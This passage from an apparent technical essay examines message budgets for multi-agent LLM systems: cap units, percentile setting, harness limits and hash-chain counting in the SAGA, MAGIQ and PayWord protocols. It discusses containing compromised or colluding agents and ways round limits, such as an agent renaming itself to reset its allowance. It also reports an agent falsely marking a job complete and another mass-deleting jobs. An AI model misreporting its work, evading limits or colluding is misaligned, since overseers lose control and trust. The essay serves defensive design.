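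Messages made the most difference when everyone wanted the same outcome. In a stag hunt, players do best if they all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone loses out. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot study with four players who could send one-word messages. In groups of four different models, messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. Groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them. If one word is enough, a cap has to be close to zero to prevent this kind of coordination.

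*TodyComm* (2026) comes closest to testing a hard cap in a hostile setting. It limited how many other agents each agent could send to or receive from. When four of six agents were adversarial, the group was substantially more accurate with a limit of one than with no limit. This supports restricting contacts, but the system had also learned which links to keep, and the experiment did not limit how many messages agents could send over each link.

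### Why a message cap does not cap information

A count of messages ignores how much each one contains. A message of L bits can take 2^L different forms, so a sequence of k messages can take

(2^L)^k = 2^(kL)

different forms. If shorter messages are also possible, this adds less than one bit per message. What matters is the product kL: one message of 400 bits can distinguish as many possibilities as 40 messages of 10 bits each.

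Suppose the two hotel agents want to fix a price for each of the next 30 nights, choosing from 1,024 possible prices. Each price takes 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024, so the whole schedule takes 300 bits, which fits in 38 characters at 8 bits each. The planner's ordinary request, "Find two nights near the conference centre for under 200 a night", takes 64 characters, or 512 bits.

An owner who wants to limit information must therefore cap the size of messages as well as their number. Even then, a price agreement can fit within a cap large enough for ordinary requests. The cap is more useful for preventing large transfers, such as sending a customer database. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues more generally that limiting information need not limit harm, because a single bit can be enough to select a damaging outcome.

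A cap on the number of messages also encourages agents to send one long message, while a cap on size encourages a series of short ones. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows this with a lookup task in which one agent holds a table of yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry they need. For a table of 64 entries, the second agent can ask for the right one in 6 bits and get a 1-bit answer. If it can't ask first, the table holder has to send all 64 bits.

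Chu and Shen tested this with limits of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. With 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when one could first ask the other, which held the table, for what it needed. They answered 74 correctly when the table holder had to send what it could without knowing the question. But writing the table more compactly removed this disadvantage for tables of up to 64 entries. The agents had no conflicting interests, so the experiment measured how a size limit affects honest work. Colluding agents could save space in the same way. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that trained agents mostly kept their performance when limited to smaller messages, although they learned more slowly in a harder task.

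### What agents lose when they talk less

Talking often helps agents avoid harm. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) gave agents a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. Agents that couldn't communicate overused it by 22% compared with those that could. Most of the conversations were about agreeing on a safe limit for its use. Counting messages can't distinguish an agreement to use less of a resource from an agreement to charge more.

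Agents adapt to a tight budget. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents answering social science questions stayed silent 39.5% of the time when their budget was 100,000 tokens, and 3% of the time when it was a million. But they may not save their messages for what matters most. *EnactToM* (2026) describes an agent that knew where an object had to go and could reach only one teammate. It tried twice to contact someone it couldn't reach, used its one successful message on a less important detail, and never passed on the location.

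*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what agents lose in tasks closer to everyday work by comparing teams that couldn't send messages, teams that could, and a single coordinator that served every user. In the teams, each agent served a different user, and all the users needed the same limited resource. In one task, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.

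| Task and model | No messages | Messages | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 70% | 84% |

The computing budget figures show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic figures show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got another.

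Cutting off messages badly hurt performance on the first task but improved it on the second. The clinic's agents could also read and write shared patient notes, so they had another way to pass on information. In the clinic, Qwen3.8-max also did better without messages, while GPT-5.6-terra did slightly worse. An owner can't assume that a given cap will affect two different jobs equally.

### Whether structure matters more than volume

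Even teams that can talk freely may do worse than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) examines why. In its main experiment, agents built software to decide which hospital patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No design could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

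The basic team had a project manager, who divided up the work, and eight programmers, who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, this team's software caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than a single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. These agents all shared a goal and had no plan to do harm, which is further evidence against the first step of the argument.

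The researchers then changed the team's design. Averaged across five Claude models, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught rose by these amounts compared with the basic team:

| Change | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| One programmer responsible for overall safety | 26 points |
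| Specification and safety lead together | 32 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4.

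On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the changes ranked similarly, but the evidence for this explanation was weaker. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points. All the models came from one company, so the results may not apply to other companies' models.

Paliskara and colleagues also found that clear roles and rules helped. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader improved results at every team size. In the clinic, three standing instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

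Neither study varied how many messages the agents could send, so they can't show exactly how much message volume matters. But they suggest that an owner would gain more by deciding who is responsible for what than by adjusting a message limit.

A third task in *Worse Together* also shows why counting sent messages can be misleading. Personal assistants had to place a group order that respected one user's special request. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But that agent could see the request when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. In reruns of the failed attempts, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time with a rule that blocked the order until the ordering agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without the rule.

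## Choosing what to count and how much to allow

An owner setting a budget first has to choose a unit. The choice matters because agents cut back on whatever the budget counts and may use more of what it leaves out. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to work within a limited number of steps. The agents made about 1.5 to 1.6 calls to outside software per step when allowed 32 steps, and about 1.9 when allowed only 10. Fitting more calls into each step is a sensible way to save steps, but a planner that saves messages in the same way will send fewer, longer ones.

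### What each unit misses

| Unit | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Rounds of conversation, including repeated attempts to persuade | Long messages |
| Bytes | Bulk transfers of data | Harmful instructions that fit in a few words |
| Tokens | Computing work | Many short messages |
| Tool calls | Actions on outside systems | A single call that starts a long-running script |
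| Sessions | New conversations | Any number of messages inside each one |
| Money | The bill | Large numbers of cheap messages |
| Time | How long an agent can run unattended | Agents that work quickly |

A money limit controls the owner's costs but can still allow many messages. If a short message costs a tenth of a cent, a $1 limit allows 1,000 of them. *CodeClash* (2025), a programming benchmark, limited agents to 30 turns and $1 for each round of editing, where a turn is one cycle in which the model acts and sees the result. The paper reports that agents almost never reached the money limit, while some models often used up their turns.

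A money limit can also take effect too late. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that update software tests, the program running the agent could check the cost only after each call to the model, so the last call could push spending over the budget. A message limit can avoid this because a program can count each message before sending it.

For coding agents, limiting turns also largely limits spending. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the size of the tool outputs accounted for 4%. The model rereads the earlier conversation at every turn, so each extra turn adds to the bill. This relationship was measured on ordinary work, where the median tool output was under 300 tokens, and would not hold for an attacker who deliberately sent enormous messages.

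Tokens measure computing work more directly, but it is hard to predict how many a task will need. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models attempted 500 software problems four times each. The attempt that used the most tokens on a problem typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take were also a weak predictor of token use. About 6.7% of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

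Messages are also easier to check than tokens or spending when the agents belong to different owners. The hotel agent can count the messages it receives from the planner and measure their length, but it can't see how many tokens the planner used while thinking or what the planner's owner paid for them. A reasonable combination for the travel planner is a limit on the number of messages, a maximum size for each message, and a separate spending limit on the account that pays for the model.

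### A pair of agents, one agent or a whole task

A limit on each pair of agents stops one agent from taking up too much of another's attention, but it does little to limit the total. Under SAGA's contact rules, the Provider keeps a separate counter for each pair, even when a rule covers many agents. If the hotel agent's owner lets any agent from a company make 25 contacts, each of that company's agents gets its own 25, so a company with 200 agents could make 5,000.

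A limit on each agent covers everything it does, so a difficult trip on Monday can use up the planner's messages for Tuesday. A limit on each task avoids this, but an agent that receives many tasks gets many budgets.

It is also useful to give each agent a limit that refills gradually. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes why engineers at Anthropic wanted one. An agent was cleaning up old computing jobs when a fault removed the filter that selected them, and it deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds. A neighbouring team then capped deletions per hour. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the deletions after a few tens of jobs.

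How a limit refills also matters. A budget that resets to 40 messages at the start of every hour allows 80 within a few minutes, if the agent sends 40 just before the reset and 40 just after. A budget that holds at most 40 and regains one message every 90 seconds has the same hourly rate but never allows such a burst. It still permits about 1,000 messages in the first day, so somebody has to monitor the total.

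These limits all work only if the agent can't choose its own identity. Malhotra points out that an agent that has used up the allowance for "Sachin" could call itself "Sachin two" and start again. In his design, a separate program between the agent and the network attaches the identity to each request, and the agent can't change it.

The planner's 40-message task budget can work alongside a share for each helper and a daily limit for the planner as a whole. Budgets renew with every trip, so the daily limit caps the total across trips.

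### Setting the number

The owner can start from records of successful work. Suppose a company lets its planner book trips without a message limit and records how many messages it sends in each of 100 successful trips. Half the trips take at most 15 messages, 75 take at most 20, 90 at most 25, 95 at most 30, and 99 at most 40, while the longest takes 58. These figures are invented, but the median is close to the 15 messages suggested by the calendar conversation that Syros and colleagues recorded.

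The table shows how many of these trips each cap would cut off. It also shows R, the expected number of helpers that a compromised planner would compromise. As before, each message has an independent 5% chance of success, and the planner divides its messages as evenly as possible among three helpers.

| Message cap | Successful trips cut off | R for a compromised planner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 0.87 |
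| 25 | 10% | 1.04 |
| 30 | 5% | 1.20 |
| 40 | 1% | 1.49 |
| 60 | 0% | 1.92 |

A cap of 40 stops a runaway conversation while interrupting only one successful trip in 100. To keep R below 1, the planner's owner would need a cap of 23 or lower, which would interrupt more than a tenth of successful trips. An attack may also need only a few messages. In *PsychoPass* (2026), successful multi-turn attacks on language models took 3.3 turns on average. The owner would therefore do better to set the cap at 40 to stop runaway conversations and rely on other defences against a spreading attack.

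The records should exclude failed runs, because they tend to be longer. *ReCast* (2026) collected 1,044 successful agent runs, which averaged 17.2 steps, and 1,496 failed ones, which averaged 25.9. Including the failed runs raises the average to 22.3, so a cap based on all the runs would mainly give more room to failures. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones.

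The closest data on delegated work come from *SearchSwarm* (2026), in which a main agent sends research questions to sub-agents. The main agent most often called sub-agents 2 to 5 times when its final answer was correct, but the number of calls varied more and was often much higher when the answer was wrong.

This helps explain why a fairly strict cap can work. *More with Less*, a study of coding agents, recommends a cap at the 75th percentile of turns in unrestricted runs, which reduced costs by 24% to 68% with little effect on the number of problems solved. The planner's records contain only successes, so a cap at their 75th percentile would lose a quarter of the trips. The owner therefore needs to know which runs a percentile came from to interpret it.

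A cap that suits one model may be wrong for another. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 69.6% of tasks with an average of 7.2 tool calls (calls to outside software) per dialogue, while GLM-5.2 completed 67.9% with an average of 17.4. The right cap also depends on the type of work. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that successful customer-service conversations averaged 6.2 tool calls for airlines and 14.7 for basketball. An owner who changes the planner's model or gives it a new kind of task should collect new records.

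Small samples are another source of error. If 100 trips are typical of future ones and the owner sets the cap at the longest of them, the chance that the next trip exceeds it is at most 1 in 101, since each of the 101 trips is equally likely to be the longest. The owner would need 999 recorded trips to lower that chance to 1 in 1,000. Records made under an earlier cap are also misleading, because they don't show how long the interrupted runs would have lasted. In *EngiWorld* (2026), 57% of runs on tasks involving several engineering programs reached the turn limit. GPT-5.6 Sol reached it in 21% of its runs, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max each reached it in 79%.

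Even good records can't show exactly what a new cap will do, because an agent may plan differently if it believes it has 20 messages rather than 60. *OfficeTown* (2026) estimates success at several turn limits by checking which recorded runs had finished within each one, and notes that this differs from running the agents again under each limit.

### How often to check back with the Provider

In SAGA, the receiving agent's owner must also choose how many requests each access token covers before the sender has to return to the Provider. Syros and colleagues note that a larger quota means fewer visits to the Provider but gives a compromised agent longer to act without interruption.

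An agent making m requests with a quota of Q per token needs m/Q visits, rounded up. For 100 requests, that is 20 visits with a quota of 5, 10 with a quota of 10, 4 with a quota of 25, and 2 with a quota of 50. Raising the quota from 5 to 10 saves ten visits and lets a compromised agent send five more requests before its next check. Raising it from 25 to 50 saves only two visits and lets the agent send 25 more.

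This favours a small quota, provided it is large enough for a normal conversation. Syros and colleagues used a quota of 10 in their tests, and each calendar agent sent five messages. Visits to the Provider help only if something can change between them. If the hotel agent's owner has noticed abuse and blocked the planner, the Provider will refuse the next key. Otherwise, the planner gets another token until its allowance of keys runs out.

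### Limits in existing agent software

Agent software usually runs the model inside a harness, a program that carries out the model's requests and returns the results. The harness is a convenient place to set a limit. For example, mini-SWE-agent, the harness used in *CodeClash*, has settings for the maximum number of steps and cost. After each action, it shows the model the current step, the amount spent so far and both limits.

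*Forage V2* (2026) has agents work in rounds and limits the number of turns per round, the time for each call to an agent, and the number of rounds per run. With 15 turns per round and, for example, 8 rounds, an agent could take up to 120 turns. With fewer turns per round, a separate evaluating agent can review the work more often, but the working agent can do less in each round.

A written instruction is a weaker control than a limit in the software. Malhotra reports that a sentence of guidance in a text file worked about 80% of the time. A program that counts requests and blocks any over the limit works even when the model doesn't follow instructions, and text injected into the model's conversation can't override it.

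Harness limits have two weaknesses as communication budgets. They usually count the model's turns, and one turn might send several messages to other agents or none. They also run on the owner's side, so an attacker who controls the planner's harness can remove the limit, and the hotel agent cannot tell.

### How agents perform under a budget

Tight limits reduce the quality of the work, although the loss usually shrinks as the limit grows. *EarthVerse* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 scientific tasks with different turn limits. Its score was 47.2 with 12 turns, 53.5 with 24 and 59.9 with 96, so the first 12 extra turns helped about as much as the next 72.

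The effect of a money limit depends heavily on the agent. In *TestEvo-Bench*, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 70.6% of test-writing tasks with about $3 per task and on 44.2% with $1. SWE-Agent, another harness, fell from 59.5% to 18.8% with the same model. Agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less. These figures probably overstate the effect of the limit, because the benchmark counted any recorded run that had cost more than $1 as a failure and gave the agents no chance to economise.

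Telling an agent how much of its budget remains can help it economise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this with agents that searched the web for hard-to-find facts. After each search or page visit, the agent saw how many it had used and how many remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of questions correctly with this information and a limit of 10 uses per tool. Without it, the model scored 10.3% with a limit of 10 and 12.6% with a limit of 100. The informed agent could match the score from the larger limit partly because only 0.8% of questions required more than 50 uses.

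Smaller models may need training as well. Lamb and colleagues told their agents the total and remaining budget at every turn, but before training, the 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37% of tasks within a 36-step limit, and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 19%. Training that penalised overspending substantially improved both success and compliance. Giving an over-budget run a score of −1 generally produced the best compliance, but a score of 0 led to more successful work within the budget, perhaps because the harsher penalty made agents too hesitant near the limit.

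Agents seem to handle a limit on messages much better than a limit on time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer with a time limit of between four and six minutes. For each message, the simulation deducted the time it would take to speak it aloud.

| Limit | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
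|---|---|
| Time, stated only at the start | 4% |
| Time, with the remaining seconds shown at every turn | 32% |
| 5 to 9 turns | 98% to 100% |

The agents in the timed negotiations exchanged about seven messages on average, so they had roughly as much opportunity to talk as those with a turn limit. They could count turns but had no clock. A planner with both a message budget and a time budget should therefore see how much of each remains. The benefit of showing the remaining time varies between models, and in some tests a phrase conveying urgency worked better than a countdown.

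### When the budget runs out

The simplest response to an exhausted budget is to stop. In MAGIQ, specified by Avizheh and colleagues, a responder that has used up its quota sends a message to report this and closes the connection. This is safe for a conversation that only exchanges information, but it can be costly if the planner has booked a non-refundable flight and the budget runs out before it reserves a hotel. The owner can reduce this risk by reserving a few messages that the planner may use only to confirm or cancel something it has started.

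Another option is to return whatever the agent has finished. The user then needs to know that the work is incomplete, but the agent may report it as complete. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes an agent that marked a job of millions of items complete after producing 49 answers, with about 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left. The harness, rather than the agent, should therefore note with the returned work that the budget ran out and list the steps that have no confirmed result.

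The agent could also ask for more. Granting the request can be worthwhile, since some results improved substantially when *Agent in a Bottle* repeated 21 runs that had reached the token limit without stopping them there. But an agent's own estimate of what it needs is a poor basis for deciding whether to grant more. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate how much more they would need in four kinds of task, and underestimates were more common than overestimates in every combination of model and task. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task achievable more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

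An agent's prediction that it will fail is more useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping at the first such prediction would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An owner can reasonably stop a task when the agent says it is impossible, but should ask for evidence of progress before granting a request for more messages.

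Some systems grant the extension by rule. *More with Less* found that extending the limit on demand cut costs by a further 12% to 24% compared with a fixed limit, with similar or better results. As *EET* (2026) describes the method, the agent starts with a limit at the 25th percentile of turns and gets one extension, to the 50th. The travel company could set a first limit of 20 messages and allow one extension to 40. Of the trips in its records, 75 would finish within the first limit, 24 would need the extension, and one would still be cut off. This saves money if the harness checks for progress before extending. If the extension is automatic, a compromised planner can send 40 messages, just as it could with a fixed limit of 40.

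Requiring a person to approve each extension adds a check only if that person sometimes refuses. Suppose the company books 1,000 trips a week and one planner is compromised and always uses its full budget. With a limit of 20, the approver receives about 250 honest requests and one malicious one, and someone who approves all the honest requests will probably approve the malicious one too. With a limit of 40, there are about 10 honest requests, and the approver has time to read them. A tighter limit can provide less protection if it produces more requests than anyone can examine. Approval also has to come from outside the agent. The deletion cap that Malhotra describes has an override for exceptional cases, but it does not work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command.

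An attacker can also exhaust a budget on purpose. A malicious hotel agent could answer every request with another question, and each reply would use one of the planner's messages. If all three helpers drew on the same 40 messages, the hotel agent could use up most of them and leave the planner unable to book a flight. Allotting the hotel agent only 10 of the 40 messages would limit the loss to those 10.

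The receiving side has a similar weakness in SAGA. The hotel agent's owner uploads a batch of one-time keys, and the Provider refuses new contacts when the batch is empty, even from agents with their own allowance left. If the batch contains 100 keys and each agent from one company may use 25, four of that company's agents can use them all and lock out every other customer. The owner can upload more keys at any time, but automating this would remove the limit on total contacts.

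## Counting messages between two agents

A compromised planner could lie about how many messages it has sent, so SAGA and MAGIQ both have the receiving agent count them against the owner's limit. SAGA uses a simple count, and MAGIQ uses a hash chain.

### SAGA's quota token

To contact the hotel agent, the planner first asks the Provider for one of the one-time public keys that the hotel agent's owner has uploaded. Each agent then combines one of its own secret keys with one of the other's public keys. This standard technique, called Diffie-Hellman key exchange, gives both agents the same shared key without either sending it. The hotel agent uses the shared key to encrypt a token, which contains a random number, the time of issue, an expiry time, the maximum number of requests and the planner's public access key.

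The hotel agent sends the token to the planner and keeps a copy. The planner attaches the token to every request, and each time the hotel agent checks that it issued the token to this planner, that the token hasn't expired and that it still has uses left. If the TLS connection drops, the planner can reconnect and keep using the same token, but the count doesn't reset.

Syros and colleagues tested this with agents that tried to cheat. The receiving agent closed the connection when an agent presented a token that had expired or been used up, or one stolen from another agent, because the access key inside the stolen token didn't match. An agent with a valid token of its own got through, but only until it reached the quota or the expiry time. An attacker who copies the planner's keys along with its token can pose as the planner, but the attacker and the planner then share one quota.

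The encryption alone doesn't enforce the limit, because the planner can derive the same shared key and could encrypt its own token that allows 1,000 requests instead of 10. The hotel agent could detect the change only from its stored copy of the token and its own count of requests. The quota therefore depends on the hotel agent's records. The planner's owner didn't choose the quota, can't check the count and can't limit the hotel agent's replies.

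### The hash chain in PayWord

MAGIQ's method comes from a scheme for very small payments. In *PayWord and MicroMint*, Rivest and Shamir (1996) wanted to let people buy web pages for about a cent each. Signing every payment would have taken too much computing time. A typical workstation of the period could produce two signatures or 20,000 hashes a second, so they designed PayWord to need one signature for a whole series of payments, then one hash for each payment.

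The buyer starts by picking a random value, w₁₀₀ if she wants enough for 100 payments. She hashes it to get w₉₉, hashes that to get w₉₈, and continues down to w₀:

wᵢ = h(wᵢ₊₁)

This series is a hash chain. Anyone who has w₂ can calculate w₁ and w₀, but nobody can in practice calculate w₂ from w₁, because that would require reversing the hash function. The buyer then signs a commitment that contains w₀, the date, the name of one vendor and a certificate from a broker (the company that settles the accounts).

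To pay the first cent, the buyer reveals w₁. The vendor hashes it and checks that the result is w₀. For the second cent, the buyer reveals w₂, which must hash to w₁, and so on. At the end of the day, the vendor sends the broker the commitment and the last value it received, for example w₃₇. The broker hashes it 37 times, arrives at w₀ and pays 37 cents. The vendor can't claim 38, because only the buyer knows w₃₈.

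In PayWord, the vendor has to remember each commitment until it expires, or the buyer could spend the same chain twice. The buyer can skip values, so revealing w₇ right after w₂ pays five cents. A payment doesn't specify what it is for, so if the vendor sends the wrong page, the revealed value proves only that the buyer paid.

The chain doesn't limit how much the buyer spends, because she signs her own commitments and can start a new chain whenever she likes. Brokers who want a spending limit have to add one separately. For the chain to work as a budget, someone other than the spender has to sign the commitments.

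### How MAGIQ turns the chain into a limit

In MAGIQ, the agent builds the chain, but its user's software signs it. The planner doesn't hold the user's private key, so it can't authorise a longer chain for itself. Avizheh and colleagues number the values in the opposite direction from PayWord, starting at the secret end, and put more into each hash:

sⱼ = H(sⱼ₋₁, j, session, peer)

Here j is the step number, "session" identifies the session, and "peer" names the agent that will receive the messages. For a budget of n messages, the planner calculates s₁ to sₙ from a starting value s₀, called the seed. It sends sₙ to the user's software, which signs the pair (sₙ, n).

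sₙ alone doesn't identify the agent or session the chain is for, so the software has to count the chains it signs. Otherwise, a compromised planner could ask for another one. The software also has to be available whenever a session opens, which SAGA doesn't require.

The two agents then open the session as follows:

1. The planner gets a signed authorisation from the Provider to contact the hotel agent. It includes a number that the Provider uses only once.
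2. The planner draws a random value r₁, builds its chain and gets the user's signature.
3. It sends an opening message with r₁, its identity details, its message and time limits, and the last two values of the chain, sₙ and sₙ₋₁. It signs this message with its own key and attaches the Provider's and the user's signatures.
4. The hotel agent checks the signatures. It also hashes sₙ₋₁ with the number n, the session and its own name, and checks that the result is sₙ. It then sets a counter for the planner to n and subtracts one.
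5. The hotel agent builds a second chain for its own replies, and its owner's software signs that one. It draws a random value r₂, calculates a session key H(r₁, r₂), and answers with r₂, its own limits and the last two values of its chain. It protects the answer with an HMAC tag under the session key.
6. The planner makes the corresponding checks and starts a counter for the hotel agent.

Every later message contains a request or a reply, the sender's next chain value, the latest value received from the other side, and a tag computed over all of these. The receiver checks the tag, hashes the new chain value once, compares the result with the previous value, and subtracts one from its counter. The two chain values fix each message's place in the conversation, so an attacker on the network can't replay or reorder messages.

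The second chain lets the planner stop listening to a hotel agent that has used up its own budget, a protection that SAGA doesn't give the planner's side. The counters have no effect if both agents ignore the limits.

As specified, the opening message uses up a chain value but contains no request. A budget of 10 messages to the hotel agent therefore leaves 9 for requests, so an owner should set the budget one higher than the number of requests the task needs.

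A broken connection can leave the two agents disagreeing about which value comes next. Suppose the planner sends its fourth message, and the connection fails before the planner learns whether it arrived. After reconnecting, the planner may send a value that skips one, which the hotel agent will reject because it checks only a single link. The protocol covers reconnecting but not this disagreement. PayWord's rule for skipped values would solve it, because the hotel agent could hash across the gap and count both messages against the planner's limit.

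### A chain of five, worked by hand

Real hash values are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function. The function squares the current value in the chain, adds a three-digit label and keeps the last three digits of the result as the next value. The label's digits are the agent's number, the session number and the step number. The flight agent is number 1, the hotel agent is number 2 and the session is number 7, so step 1 with the hotel agent has the label 271.

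The planner picks 413 as its seed and calculates five steps:

| Step | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 413² + 271 = 170,840 | 840 |
| 2 | 840² + 272 = 705,872 | 872 |
| 3 | 872² + 273 = 760,657 | 657 |
| 4 | 657² + 274 = 431,923 | 923 |
| 5 | 923² + 275 = 852,204 | 204 |

The user's software signs the pair (204, 5). The planner then reveals the other values in reverse order, and the hotel agent repeats one calculation from the table each time:

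| Message | Value revealed | Must lead to | Messages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opening) | 923 | 204 | 4 |
| 2 | 657 | 923 | 3 |
| 3 | 872 | 657 | 2 |
| 4 | 840 | 872 | 1 |
| 5 | 413 | 840 | 0 |

If the planner attempts a sixth message, an honest hotel agent refuses it, whatever it contains, because the counter is at zero. Even if the hotel agent had lost count and asked for one more link, with the label 270, the planner would need a number whose square plus 270 ends in 413. No such number exists, because its square would have to end in 143 and no square ends in 3. With a real hash function, a suitable value might exist, but nobody could feasibly find it.

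The planner then tries to reuse the chain with the flight agent, presenting the signed pair (204, 5) and the value 923. The flight agent uses its own number in the label, calculates 923² + 175 = 852,104, gets 104 instead of 204, and rejects the session. If the hash didn't include the peer's name, both agents would get the same result and accept. The planner could then use one signature to send five messages to each of its three helpers, 15 in total.

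Including the session also stops the planner from reusing a chain with the same agent. If the planner returns to the hotel agent in session 8 with its old chain, the hotel agent calculates 923² + 285 = 852,214 and gets 214. This works only if the new session has a new number, because a planner that presented the old chain under the old number, 7, would pass every hash check. Avizheh and colleagues assume that the receiving agent stores the one-time number in each authorisation from the Provider, which stops the planner from reusing an old authorisation. But the authorisation doesn't include the session identifier, so the planner could combine a new authorisation with an old session number. The hotel agent therefore also needs to store past session numbers or take part in choosing them. PayWord's vendors had to keep a similar record.

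The step number shows the receiver each value's position in the chain. Suppose the labels left it out, and the planner built a chain of eight but told its user's software that the length was five. All eight links would be valid, so a receiver that checked links without counting them would accept eight messages. With step numbers, the signed value has to come from step 5, and the chain has no valid link before step 1. An honest receiver's counter would also stop the planner after five messages, so the step number is mostly a second safeguard.

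### What the chain adds to a signed number

An honest hotel agent could enforce a five-message limit without a chain. The user's software could sign the statement "this planner may send the hotel agent 5 messages in session 7", and the hotel agent could check the signature once, count the messages, and refuse a sixth. The flight agent would reject the statement because it names the hotel agent. The limit would be exactly as strong as one enforced with a chain, and the user would still set it.

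In MAGIQ, every message already has an HMAC tag, which shows the hotel agent that the message came from the planner. The chain value also authenticates the message with little computation, but this repeats the tag's assurance. PayWord needed the chain for authentication because the buyer didn't sign individual payments, so the revealed value was the vendor's only assurance that a payment was genuine. The chain also marks the order of messages, but a message number covered by the same HMAC tag would do this too.

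The chain also makes the count easier to recover. A hotel agent that loses its counter but still has the signed pair and the latest value can hash forward from the latest value until it reaches the signed one. The number of steps equals the number of messages. If the agent also loses the latest value, the planner can start again from the beginning, just as it could with a signed number.

More importantly, a chain provides evidence to someone outside the conversation. If the hotel agent claims to have received three messages, a plain counter gives an outsider no reason to believe it. With a chain, the hotel agent can show the signed pair (204, 5) and the value 872. The outsider hashes 872 three times, gets 204 and concludes that the planner revealed at least three values. The hotel agent can't inflate the number because it doesn't know the values the planner hasn't revealed.

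This would be useful if the hotel agent charged by the message. It is less useful to an owner checking whether the planner has sent too many messages, because the hotel agent can understate the count by withholding the latest values. If neither side charges for messages or needs to audit them, a signed number and a counter would be simpler and work just as well.

### A seed that both agents can calculate

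This evidence depends on the receiver being unable to work out values that the sender hasn't yet revealed. Rivest and Shamir had the buyer start from a random value, which made it hard for anyone else to work out the rest of the chain. Avizheh and colleagues also call the seed random in their overview, but the protocol calculates it from a formula:

s₀ = PRF(session, sender, receiver, chain number)

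A pseudorandom function (PRF) normally takes a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without that key. The inputs here are the session identifier, the names of the two agents and a chain number that starts at 0, with no secret key. The hotel agent knows all these inputs and needs the session identifier to check each link.

The appendices don't specify a secret either. They repeat the formula without a key, and the security proof treats the PRF as a random oracle, an idealised public function that anyone may query. In the formal model, the session identifier includes a hash of the task, which might be hard for an outsider to guess. The hotel agent can still compute the seed, because it must have the identifier.

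The last step of the protocol also requires a seed that the receiver can calculate. When the counter for the planner reaches zero, the hotel agent calculates the seed, s₀, from the formula and compares it with the final value it received. But it could also calculate s₀ at the start, and from that every other value in the chain. If the seed were secret, the hotel agent couldn't make the final check, so the check is incompatible with the description of the seed as random.

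With the toy function, the hotel agent could work out 413 as soon as the session opened, and then 840, 872, 657 and 923. After receiving one message, it could show an outsider 413 and claim that the planner had sent all five. Rivest and Shamir suggest that a PayWord chain could have ten thousand values. If PayWord had the same flaw, a vendor could sell one page for a cent and collect $100.

The message limit still holds, because an honest hotel agent stops at five and knowing the seed doesn't help the planner send a sixth message. Someone on the network who worked out the chain still couldn't produce valid tags without the session key. The seed formula weakens only the evidence of how many messages the planner sent, but that evidence was the chain's main advantage over a signed number.

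The simplest repair is to choose s₀ at random, as PayWord does, and drop the final check. This would lose little, because the check happens only after the hotel agent has accepted every message, and the counter and step numbers already limit the chain's length. To keep the check, the planner could calculate the seed with a fresh secret key for each chain and reveal that key with its last message.

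### Evidence of what a message said

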